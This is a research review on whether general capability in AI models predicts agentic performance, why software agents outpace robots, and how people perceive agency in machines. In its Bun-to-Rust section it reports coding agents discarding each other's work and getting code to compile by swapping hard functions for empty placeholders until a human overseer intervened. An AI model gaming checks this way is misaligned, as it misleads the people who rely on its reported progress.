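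A later analysis, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), estimates four abilities for each model and predicts scores left out of the analysis much better than a version with a single ability. One of the four is agentic capability, which mainly reflects benchmarks with long tasks, such as SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index. By its estimates, the best models of August 2026 had passed every group of humans on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts, but were only just reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agentic tasks.

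The evidence for exactly four abilities is weak. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the analysts got a single set of abilities only after adding assumptions, such as that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Separate abilities can also be correlated, just as people with long arms usually have long legs.

### The Capabilities Index and time horizons

Epoch also combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on that scale. Models score higher if they do better on harder benchmarks. The index can compare old and new models that took different tests, as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

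METR's time horizons measure agency more directly, because models have to complete the tasks without human help. The table compares the index with the 50% time horizon. The first two rows give both measures for the same model.

| Date | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) |
| August 2025 | 150 (GPT-5) | 214 minutes (GPT-5) |
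| 2026 | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |

The index values come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), and the horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR's March 2026 correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the series can't show how far past 16 hours the best models have gone.

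Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the index rose by 24 points and the time horizon doubled about six times, or roughly once every four points. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's score would correspond to a horizon of about 64 hours, well beyond what METR can measure reliably. But two models aren't enough to establish a rate, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the distances between scores on the index depend on modelling assumptions, so a four-point gain may not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

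If measures of general capability and agency both rise over time, we can conclude that progress in general capability didn't come at the expense of agency, but we can't tell whether the more capable of two models released in the same month is likely to be the better agent. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, but among eight-year-olds, height is a poor predictor of vocabulary.

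Epoch notes in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which helps explain the high correlations for METR's time horizons. Those correlations cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI measures the agreement between benchmarks by rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The median correlation between individual benchmarks and the index was 0.90, but the index uses those benchmarks as inputs. METR's time horizons appear to be one of the inputs, so a high correlation between the index and the horizons would partly result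 from that overlap.

### Predicting how models perform as agents

A fairer test is to predict agentic scores from separate tests of other abilities. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14 models and four agentic benchmarks, including GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, using small sets of questions chosen from 19 non-agentic benchmarks. For models left out of the fitting, the predictions were off by less than four percentage points on average, and their rank correlation with the actual scores was above 0.80.

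This result shows that cheap tests can predict agentic performance, but it may overstate the role of general ability. Song and colleagues started with benchmarks containing nearly 60,000 questions and picked the questions that best predicted agentic scores. Some of those benchmarks test planning, debugging and the correct use of tools. A model could do well on the chosen questions because it has the skills agents need, even if its abilities aren't very broad.

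The link looks weaker in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The study looked at how 15 models from eight families, including several from 2026, performed on simulated banking tasks. In each task, a model has to help a customer while following rules about identity checks and confirmation. The study also had seven scores for each model, for abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and finding information in long texts.

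Guo and colleagues left out one family of models at a time and predicted its banking scores from the other families. Predictions based on the seven ability scores alone had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the real results. Adding scores for how each model planned, chose actions and recovered from mistakes raised the correlation to 0.78. These added scores came from the same banking tasks as the results they were used to predict, so the increase is less surprising than it looks.

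Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, is the clearest exception to the link. It had one of the best scores for knowledge, and judging by its ability scores, it should have carried out the tasks better than any of the other 14 models, but it came second from last. It was below average on all seven skills the researchers rated during the tasks, including keeping to the customer's goal, tracking progress and knowing when to stop. High general ability therefore doesn't guarantee success. MiniMax M3, which scored far below the others on understanding tasks and finding information, came last, as predicted, so low general ability may still hold a model back.

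Several differences could explain why Guo and colleagues found a weaker link than Song and colleagues. Guo and colleagues used the same seven scores throughout and didn't pick questions to suit the banking tasks. They also left out whole model families, so their predictions couldn't draw on a model's close relatives. They tested only one kind of work, where a model's tendency to break a few rules could have a large effect on its score.

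Other comparisons also suggest a moderate link at best. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests how well models interpret images in agentic tasks. Its model rankings only partly matched those of general benchmarks, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.67. One section correlated more strongly, at 0.895, with another agentic benchmark, an interactive test of physical tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten models and found that their scores on ordinary tests of reading long texts were a poor predictor of how well the models worked as agents, especially at coding and using tools.

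### Having an ability and using it

A model may have every skill a job requires and still do it badly because it doesn't use them fully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their measure compares a model's result with the best result it could have achieved using the abilities it already has:

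Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the same abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

For example, suppose that two models try to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and that choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. One model measures well enough to reach 17.5 cm but reaches only 17 cm. It gains 2 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.5 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.8. The other measures so badly that it could reach at most 16.5 cm, which it does. Its goal-directedness is 1, even though its tower is shorter.

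Everitt and colleagues used four tasks with three to five simulated blocks.

- Information Gathering asks for the tallest tower of two blocks. The model doesn't know the heights, and each measurement contains some error, so it should measure each block several times.
- Cognitive Effort gives the heights and asks how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- Plan and Execute also requires the model to build the two towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
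- The Combined task is the same as Plan and Execute, but the model has to measure the blocks first.

To find out what each model could achieve, the researchers tested the necessary skills separately. For the first task, they asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always chooses the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulated builder's average result is the best the model could be expected to achieve.

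The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Both seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined task, though these small gaps could be due to chance. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did relatively well overall, but on one attempt at the Combined task it measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and built its towers without doing so.

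GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at arranging blocks when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait.

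Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed. Some of the shortfall may reflect other goals from training. Developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, which could discourage them from taking a fifth measurement. Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length, because these often made up the responses that the simulated world was supposed to give. The results therefore may not apply to current models, nearly all of which reason at length.

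These results distinguish goal-directedness from skill at stacking blocks, but not from general capability, which the block tasks don't measure. They also suggest one reason models with similar abilities can differ as agents. A model that stops measuring too soon needs someone to check its work, which lowers its independent execution.

### Shared training and missing systems

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that general ability causes agency, because developers now train the same models for both. Epoch describes two possible explanations for its first component, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything, so a developer who raises it also gets better agents. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them and developers work to improve each one.

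Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' behavior differed by developer. Almost every OpenAI model planned less than average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 were among the models that planned most. Planning more doesn't always mean planning well, but these patterns suggest that a developer's choices shape agents in ways that general ability doesn't determine.

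*APTBench* (2025) gives more direct evidence about training. It tests language models after their first stage of training, before developers turn them into assistants. Qwen3-4B scored 59.2% higher than SmolLM3-3B on agentic software questions, although their designs and sizes are similar. *APTBench* attributes the gap mainly to whether the training data included material suited to agents. This is plausible, but the models come from different developers, so their data probably also differed in other ways.

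Agentic benchmarks are imperfect measures of agenticness too. Lassiter and Bent object that the tests in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard measure specific capabilities, such as competitive programming, rather than the dimensions of agenticness. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of AI risk, some about agency, and judged that none showed high validity outside the laboratory. They also count generality as part of agency, so their judgment about agency can't show whether the two are linked.

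Language models with greater general capability clearly tend to score higher as agents. The correlation is strong when a comparison covers models from several years or uses questions chosen to predict agentic scores. Among models from about the same time, with broader tests of ability, the correlations are mostly between about 0.4 and 0.7, so general capability is a useful but unreliable predictor of a model's performance as an agent.

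These figures don't apply to AI systems in general, because nearly every system in the data is a language model with broad knowledge. AlphaFold and the Waymo car can't take most of the tests, so they are left out. If three language models scored 2, 3 and 4 for generality and 1, 2 and 3 for agenticness, the correlation would be 1. Adding two driverless vehicles that scored 1 for generality and 3 and 4 for agenticness would lower it to −0.27. The figure for all AI systems would depend on which systems we count and how many of them are narrow, and nobody has drawn up a representative list.

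## Why software can be more agentic than a robot

Those benchmarks consist of digital work, so they exclude driverless cars and can't show whether having a body makes a system more or less agentic. A large programming job from 2026 shows that a system can be agentic without a body, and it is a useful starting point for testing Shavit and colleagues' claim that many digital systems are more agentic than most robots.

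### Half a million lines in 11 days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes an unusually large job for coding agents. Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Sumner wrote it in the programming language Zig, and it had crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these faults because its compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects the mistakes that cause them.

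In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, into Rust while Sumner supervised. After 11 days, the Rust version passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how patterns in one language should map onto the other, and Claude wrote up the result as a guide.
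2. Claude translated three files as a trial and then all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the new version, two others looked for mistakes, and another made the corrections. This stage took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*
3. None of the new code worked yet. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents used them as a to-do list.
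4. The agents ran Bun's tests, which make over a million separate checks, and repaired whatever failed. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, copies of Claude began disrupting each other's unfinished work with commands that set aside or discard changes, so he banned those commands. Later, Claude got code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. The project would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed.

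Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was writing about his employer's product. But outsiders can check some of the result. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that the new Bun already runs in a widely used product.

The job also suited coding agents unusually well because the goal was to reproduce an existing program's behaviour, and the tests already covered much of it. Claude might do much worse on an equally large program that nobody had written before.

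### Five systems compared

The table compares the agents that worked on Bun with four kinds of robot. The ratings are rough judgements, and many could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

| System | Goal complexity | Environmental complexity | Adaptability | Independent execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents on the Bun port | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Robot vacuum | Low | Low | Low | High |
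| Scripted factory arm | Low | Low | Very low | High |
| Humanoid robot of 2026 | Low | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Driverless car | Medium | High | Medium | High |

A robot vacuum has an easy goal but meets some surprises. In *Test Bench 1.0*, a test procedure from the review site RTINGS, testers put shoes, socks, a USB cable and fake pet waste on the floor and record how often the machine avoids them, touches them or gets caught on them. A factory arm meets even fewer surprises because its owner arranges the surroundings to suit it. A typical arm repeats the same weld on identical parts and may go wrong if a part arrives in the wrong position.

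Humanoid robots can attempt more kinds of task than factory robots. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) mentions unloading dishwashers and folding clothes as typical demonstrations by robotics companies. A kitchen is more complicated than a factory cell, but these tasks are short, and a demonstration doesn't show how often the robot would need help in an unfamiliar home.

The coding agents and the driverless car both constantly cope with small surprises, and both turn to a person when they can't handle something. The agents pursue a harder goal, but the car needs less supervision, so which is more agentic depends on how we weight the components of agenticness.

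The factory arm doesn't seem to raise the same problem. It beats the coding agents on independent execution, but its reliability depends on its job being easy. Software can also repeat an easy digital job for weeks, such as copying new files to a backup disk every night. On jobs of similar difficulty, the arm has no clear advantage, so it seems fair to call the coding agents more agentic.

This supports the claim about "most robots", though that claim is weaker than it sounds. Epoch AI's 2026 review of robot autonomy excludes the large majority of industrial robots in use because they follow scripted routines or people operate them remotely. Software doesn't have to be very agentic to be more agentic than a machine that repeats the same movements all day. For each task it assesses, the review considers the best-performing robot. Comparing the best robots with the best software is more useful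 here too, because it can show whether having a body makes agency harder to achieve.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Picking up a cup feels easy because our brains do a lot of work we don't notice.

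The paradox fits the contrast between the Bun port and a humanoid that struggles with laundry. It also affects how they score under OpenAI's definition, which measures goal complexity by how hard a goal would be for a human. Folding shirts is easy for humans, so a robot that could fold any shirt in any home would gain little on goal complexity, even if engineers found it harder to build than a system that could translate Bun. Part of software's lead over robots therefore comes from measuring difficulty by what humans find hard.

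But how we measure task difficulty can't explain the whole difference between software and robots. A robot that drops a third of the plates needs supervision, which lowers its independent execution however we measure the difficulty of washing up.

### Why digital work is easier to do alone

Robots have much less data to learn from than language models do. Language models learn from trillions of words, including a vast amount of code, that people had already written for other purposes. Hardly anyone records the position of their fingers and the force of their grip while they load a dishwasher, so robot developers usually have to collect such data on purpose. Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge, a competition in household tasks for simulated robots, supplies 10,000 demonstrations, over 1,200 hours across 50 tasks, that people produced by operating a robot remotely. Driving is partly an exception,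 because cars with cameras can record data while people drive them to work.

Digital tools also have a more uniform interface than robots do. An agent can do nearly everything in a project like the Bun port by writing text, and the same command has the same effect on any computer with the same software. Robots have different joints, grippers and cameras, so a movement that works on one may fail on another. Sharrock and colleagues explain that companies such as Google DeepMind and Figure therefore use a language model to make the plan and a second model to turn each part of it into movements. They think movement limits current demonstrations more than planning does.

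A robot also has to act in real time. During the Bun port, one slow search command could stop the computer from reading or writing its disk for minutes, which only delayed the work. A humanoid that froze for minutes in the middle of a step would fall over, and a car that froze on a motorway could kill someone. According to Sharrock and colleagues, Figure uses a language model much smaller than the best available, which reduces the delay before the robot acts. Some robots may therefore have to accept weaker reasoning to react quickly.

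Software can often check automatically whether it has succeeded. Rust's compiler and Bun's tests gave the agents thousands of error reports a day, often identifying the file, without a human having to look. A robot checking whether a table is clean has to examine it from several angles and recognise a smear of jam. Automatic checks also help with training, because developers can reward a model for each success. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easier for models to improve on.

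Digital mistakes are often easy to undo as well. Programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can return to one within seconds, although undoing can cause trouble too, as it did when the copies of Claude discarded each other's work. A robot's mistakes can be permanent. When Sharrock and colleagues had language models steer a wheeled robot, one model tried to warn them about some stairs by moving closer to take a picture, and steered so badly that it drove the robot over the edge.

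A system that can both check and undo its work is much more likely to finish a long job. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the system succeeds at each with a probability of 95%, and any failure ruins the job. The system then finishes with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Now suppose that it notices every failure, undoes it and tries once more, with the same chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The system now finishes the job with a probability of 0.9975²⁰, or about 95%.

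| | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No failures can be put right | 36% | 0.6% |
| The system notices, undoes and retries half of its failures | 59% | 7% |
| The system notices, undoes and retries every failure | 95% | 78% |

A system that fails one step in 20 but can retry each failed step once does as well as a system that fails one step in 400 and can't retry. This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is too optimistic when the system doesn't know how to do the step at all. Still, the example fits METR's observation that language-model agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

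Robots wear out, and they can hurt people. Sumner ran 64 copies of Claude on one computer, which ran out of disk space and crashed several times without lasting harm. Sixty-four robots would cost much more and need charging and repairs, and someone would have to keep children away from them. Developers therefore can't let robots learn from as many mistakes as software. Safety concerns also limit how much autonomy people give robots, so a robot may work under supervision even when it could do the job alone.

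Software has these advantages only in particular kinds of digital work, and an agent loses much of its lead over a robot outside them. An assistant that emails the wrong customer or buys a non-refundable plane ticket can't undo the mistake either.

### Time horizons in software and driving

METR tested whether progress differs between kinds of work. Its main time-horizon series covers mostly software tasks, so METR used nine existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in other fields. For most of these benchmarks, it calculated the 50% time horizon from models' published scores and estimates of how long each task takes a person.

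METR used a different method for driving. It took data on Full Self-Driving, Tesla's system for cars with a human driver ready to take over, from a website that collects owners' reports. It converted the average distance between disengagements, when the system stops driving, to time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It then multiplied this time by ln 2, or about 0.69, to get the 50% horizon, which is how long a system that fails at a constant rate has an even chance of driving without a disengagement. If the average time between disengagements were 60 minutes, the 50% horizon would be about 42 minutes.

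In software, mathematics and science questions, horizons ranged from about 50 to over 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Tesla's horizon took about 20 months to double. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one growing at Tesla's rate increases only about 2.3-fold.

The comparison shows that one important physical system improved much more slowly than language models, but one product can't represent all robots. METR says that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla but doesn't publish the necessary data. Tesla's owners may also switch the system on only where they expect it to work.

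Results on computer use complicate the contrast between software and robots. On OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate ordinary programs and websites, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in the software and reasoning tests, though they grew at similar rates. METR cites the OSWorld paper's finding that over 75% of the examined failures involved inaccurate mouse clicks. The agents had often planned the right steps and then missed the button. This looks like a small version of Moravec's paradox, and it suggests that a convenient interface matters as well as the absence of a body. METR doubts that poor tools explain everything, because agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure instead of having to click on a screenshot.

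The data describe models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and language models have improved a great deal since. METR still expects time horizons for economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude between tasks, according to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in 2026.

### Robots in offices and kitchens

Butter-Bench tests planning separately from movement. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in practical jobs, had language models control a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The robot's own software handled simple navigation, so a model only had to choose commands such as "drive", "rotate", "take a photo" or "go to this point on the map". The job was to deliver butter in an office, and Sharrock and colleagues also split it into five smaller tasks.

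Each model attempted every task five times. Three people also operated the same robot through a web page, with the same commands and no advance knowledge of the tasks or the building.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best score by any model | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the entrance and find the packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
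| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in stages of at most 4 metres | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Deliver the butter from start to finish | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | — | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the six models. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its charger six seconds after announcing a delivery, before anyone could have taken the butter. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but it turned the robot to get a better view, lost its bearings and gave up. Claude did best at planning routes, though Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even through walls, and the robot sometimes drifted around the corner by accident.

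With so few attempts, the differences between models mean little, but the gap between the models and the humans is too large to be chance. The humans used the same robot and the same commands, so the robot's hardware can't explain the gap. The models had trouble understanding where they were and what the people around them were doing. Special training in reasoning about physical space doesn't seem to have helped much. A version of Gemini that Google DeepMind had trained this way averaged 27%, less than the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro.

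All these models date from 2025, so their scores underestimate how well the best models of October 2026 would do. The scores still show that a model with broad knowledge can be a poor agent when it has to deal with rooms and people, and the humans' score shows that the job was easy.

The BEHAVIOR challenge also tests movement. Its 50 household tasks include cooking, cleaning and rearranging objects, and the simulated robots have to walk or roll around a house and use both hands. Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks entries by "Q-score", the share of a task's sub-goals that the robot completes. A robot that puts away two plates when the task is to put away four earns half the credit, even though it has failed the task as a whole.

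Robot Learning Collective, the team that won in 2025, had a Q-score of 26%. It completed only 12.4% of tasks in full, and the runner-up completed 11.4%, according to Wizwand's *Robot Learning on BEHAVIOR 2025 (private)*, a page of collected benchmark results. The winning system included a rule that reopened the gripper after a failed grasp, which is the same idea as the retry example. A simulated robot doesn't wear out or injure anyone, and developers can reset its house at will, so the low scores show that perceiving, moving and finishing long jobs are difficult even without those burdens.

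Newer robot models have also done badly on *RoboLab*, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA. Cosmos3-Edge-Policy, which ranked 17th, succeeded in 26.7%, 16.8% and 15.0% of attempts in the benchmark's three sets of trials. π0, a well-known earlier model, ranked 20th, with 6.4%, 1.9% and 0.5%. These scores show that several serious attempts at a general robot model usually fail, but they come from the lower end of the table and don't show what the best robot models can do. NVIDIA reports that *RoboLab* ranks models in much the same order as a benchmark that uses real robots, but the success rates on real robots could still be quite different.

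Progress in robotics is also hard to track. According to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, robotics has many benchmarks but few up-to-date leaderboards, so it is difficult to tell which models are better.

General-purpose models are getting better at controlling robots without special training. In 2026, Anthropic tested its models on *Embody*, a set of tasks for several kinds of robot, including humanoids and four-legged machines. The composite score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. In successful runs, models could slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze, or have a robot pick up a plate from a counter and set it on a stove. None of the models could control a humanoid unless an already trained program handled the robot's movements.

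Another Anthropic experiment shows that the digital part of such work is far ahead of the physical part. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), a repost of the company's announcement, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team, which had help from an older Claude model, but the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

### What driverless cars show

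Waymo's cars are highly agentic robots. They carry passengers through city traffic without a human driver, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave them the highest autonomy score of their four examples. The cars may ask a remote human for help in rare cases, but they can still be very agentic, just like a coding agent that occasionally asks its user a question.

METR mentions that Waymo has claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, though it isn't clear how to interpret the claim. For illustration, 1,000 miles at 30 mph takes about 33 hours, which would give a 50% horizon of about 23 hours by the method METR used for Tesla. That would be strong evidence of independent execution but weak evidence of goal complexity, even though the horizon sounds comparable with that of the best coding agents. Driving for 23 hours consists of many short, similar trips, whereas a 23-hour programming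 task may need one coherent plan throughout.

Self-driving cars avoid several problems that hold back household robots. A car needs only to steer, accelerate and brake, so its movements are much simpler than a hand's. Roads have lanes, signs and rules that are similar from one street to the next. When the system is unsure what to do, the car can often stop fairly safely, which gives it some of the time to work out a response that software usually has. This suggests that the obstacles to agency come from particular features of physical work and don't apply equally to everything with a body.

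Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also single out physical action in their efficacy scale, which distinguishes three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated one, the system affects the outside world only through people, for example by advising them. In a physical one, it changes objects directly, and nobody can simply reset the results.

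| Impact within the environment | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

At any degree of impact above observation, a physical system scores one level higher on efficacy than a mediated one and two levels higher than a simulated one. A robot vacuum would presumably count as a physical system with constrained impact, so it would score 3, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. If efficacy is part of agency, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold, robots start with an advantage.

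However, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the levels represent potential impact and the accompanying risk, whereas OpenAI's definition concerns how well a system can achieve goals, whatever is at stake. An irreversible mistake raises the efficacy score because its consequences last, but it counts against a system under OpenAI's definition because the system can't try again and is less likely to finish a long job. Regulators have good reason to record physical impact, but more serious failures don't make a system more agentic in OpenAI's sense.

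The matrix also has no obvious column for coding agents that directly change live computer systems, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the columns' relative weights may need to change for particular uses.

### Does agency require a body?

Some theories hold that bodies matter to agency itself, regardless of how they affect performance. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions. An agent must be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings. It must be the source of its own activity and not merely react to events. Its actions must also serve a standard that comes from its own organisation, above all from the need to keep itself in existence. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets these conditions, because it maintains its own body and will fall apart if it doesn't find food.

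On this account, Claude is not an agent, however much code it translates, because it doesn't have to do anything to continue existing. A robot vacuum drives back to its dock when its battery runs low, which looks a little like searching for food. But if it fails to get there, it just stops until someone carries it back, and its designers chose the goal of recharging. A Waymo car doesn't maintain itself in this sense either. The theory separates living things from machines, and it gives no reason to call today's robots more agentic than today's software.

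Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, list embodiment as one of four things language models need to reach human-level general intelligence, along with a connection between symbols and real things, an understanding of causes, and memory. They argue that embodiment provides "a sort of pseudoconsciousness and autonomy" and helps a system direct its actions towards a higher goal of its own. But they use "embodiment" as short for "embodied sentience", which includes feelings and experiences. Sensors and motors alone don't provide those, so their argument doesn't apply to every system with a body.

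A system can have a body without having much agency. A remote-controlled robot can have cameras, wheels and arms, and it can change the physical world, but a person decides every movement. By OpenAI's definition, it has almost no independent execution, and it stops moving when the operator stops controlling it.

A robot and its operator together form an agent, but the person supplies the agency. Butter-Bench comes close to testing this directly, because people and language models took turns controlling the same body. The average success rate was 95% with people in control and between 7% and 40% with the models, so the ability to achieve goals changed with the controller.

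The defender could also say that a remote-controlled machine isn't properly embodied, because a body must belong to the system that controls it. But that makes control part of the definition of embodiment, so the claim becomes true largely by definition, and we learn little from it about what bodies contribute. This definition also implies, oddly, that a language model that steers a robot in the morning and repairs code in the afternoon gains and then loses a body without any change in its ability to plan.

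## Does a human-like look or manner make people see more agency?

A chatbot can talk like a person without having a body, and many robots have bodies that don't look human. Shavit and colleagues claim in a footnote that human-like features aren't part of agenticness but may make people more likely to see a system as agentic. Psychologists were studying how people see minds in machines and objects long before language models existed.

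People take three kinds of cue from a machine, and discussions of human likeness often run them together.

- Appearance includes a face, eyes, skin and a human shape.
- Manner of speaking includes a voice, a name, the word "I", and apologies or expressions of sympathy.
- Goal-directed behaviour is what the system does to reach some end, such as steering round an obstacle or choosing how to carry out an order.

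People may see agency in a robot because of its appearance, its manner of speaking, or its goal-directed behaviour. Only the first two belong to human-like design, since a cat stalking a bird also shows goal-directed behaviour. A humanoid robot that chats while it fetches a drink has all three cues, so if people credit it with agency, nobody can tell which cue was responsible. The most useful experiments change one cue and keep the others the same.

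### Agency and experience

People can mean different things when they credit a machine with a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) gave about 2,000 people photographs and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a frog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. The survey covered 18 mental capacities. Respondents compared the characters two at a time, rating, for example, whether a five-year-old girl or a chimpanzee was more able to feel pain.

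The researchers then checked which capacities went together, much as Epoch did with benchmark scores. Characters that scored high for fear also tended to score high for hunger, pain, pleasure and joy, so a single dimension, experience, could summarise them. Planning, self-control, memory, communication and thought formed a second dimension, agency. People rated the baby high on experience and very low on agency, and they rated God the opposite way.

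In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) describe agency as the capacity to do and experience as the capacity to feel. They say people rate adult humans above robots on both, with an especially striking gap in experience.

Agency in this sense is close to, but not the same as, the agenticness in OpenAI's footnote. Agency includes morality and the ability to recognise emotions, and it leaves out how long a system could work without supervision. Someone might agree that a robot can plan but still not expect it to work alone for an afternoon. Testing the footnote still requires keeping the two dimensions separate, because a face could make a robot seem more able to suffer without making it seem better at planning.

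### Why people see minds in shapes and machines

Movement alone can make people see agency. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved in and around a rectangle. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened, and only one described it in geometrical terms. The others wrote about living beings, usually people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes how viewers saw a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

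The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film had no faces and said nothing, so neither human-like appearance nor speech can explain the students' stories about them. But people can tell a story about an angry triangle without believing that a triangle can plan, and most of the students would presumably have denied believing it if asked. Their stories show how readily people describe movement in terms of intentions, but don't measure how much agency people would seriously ascribe to the shapes.

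Freire and colleagues describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's evolutionary explanation for this readiness. Mistaking a rustling bush for a predator wastes a moment, but failing to recognise a real predator can be fatal. Natural selection would therefore have favoured people who err towards seeing agents.

That explains why people are inclined to see minds, but not why they see them in some objects more than in others. In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism to explain this difference.

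- Elicited agent knowledge is what people know about human minds, which they apply to other things when something prompts them to. According to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article about Epley's research, eyes or a voice can be such a prompt.
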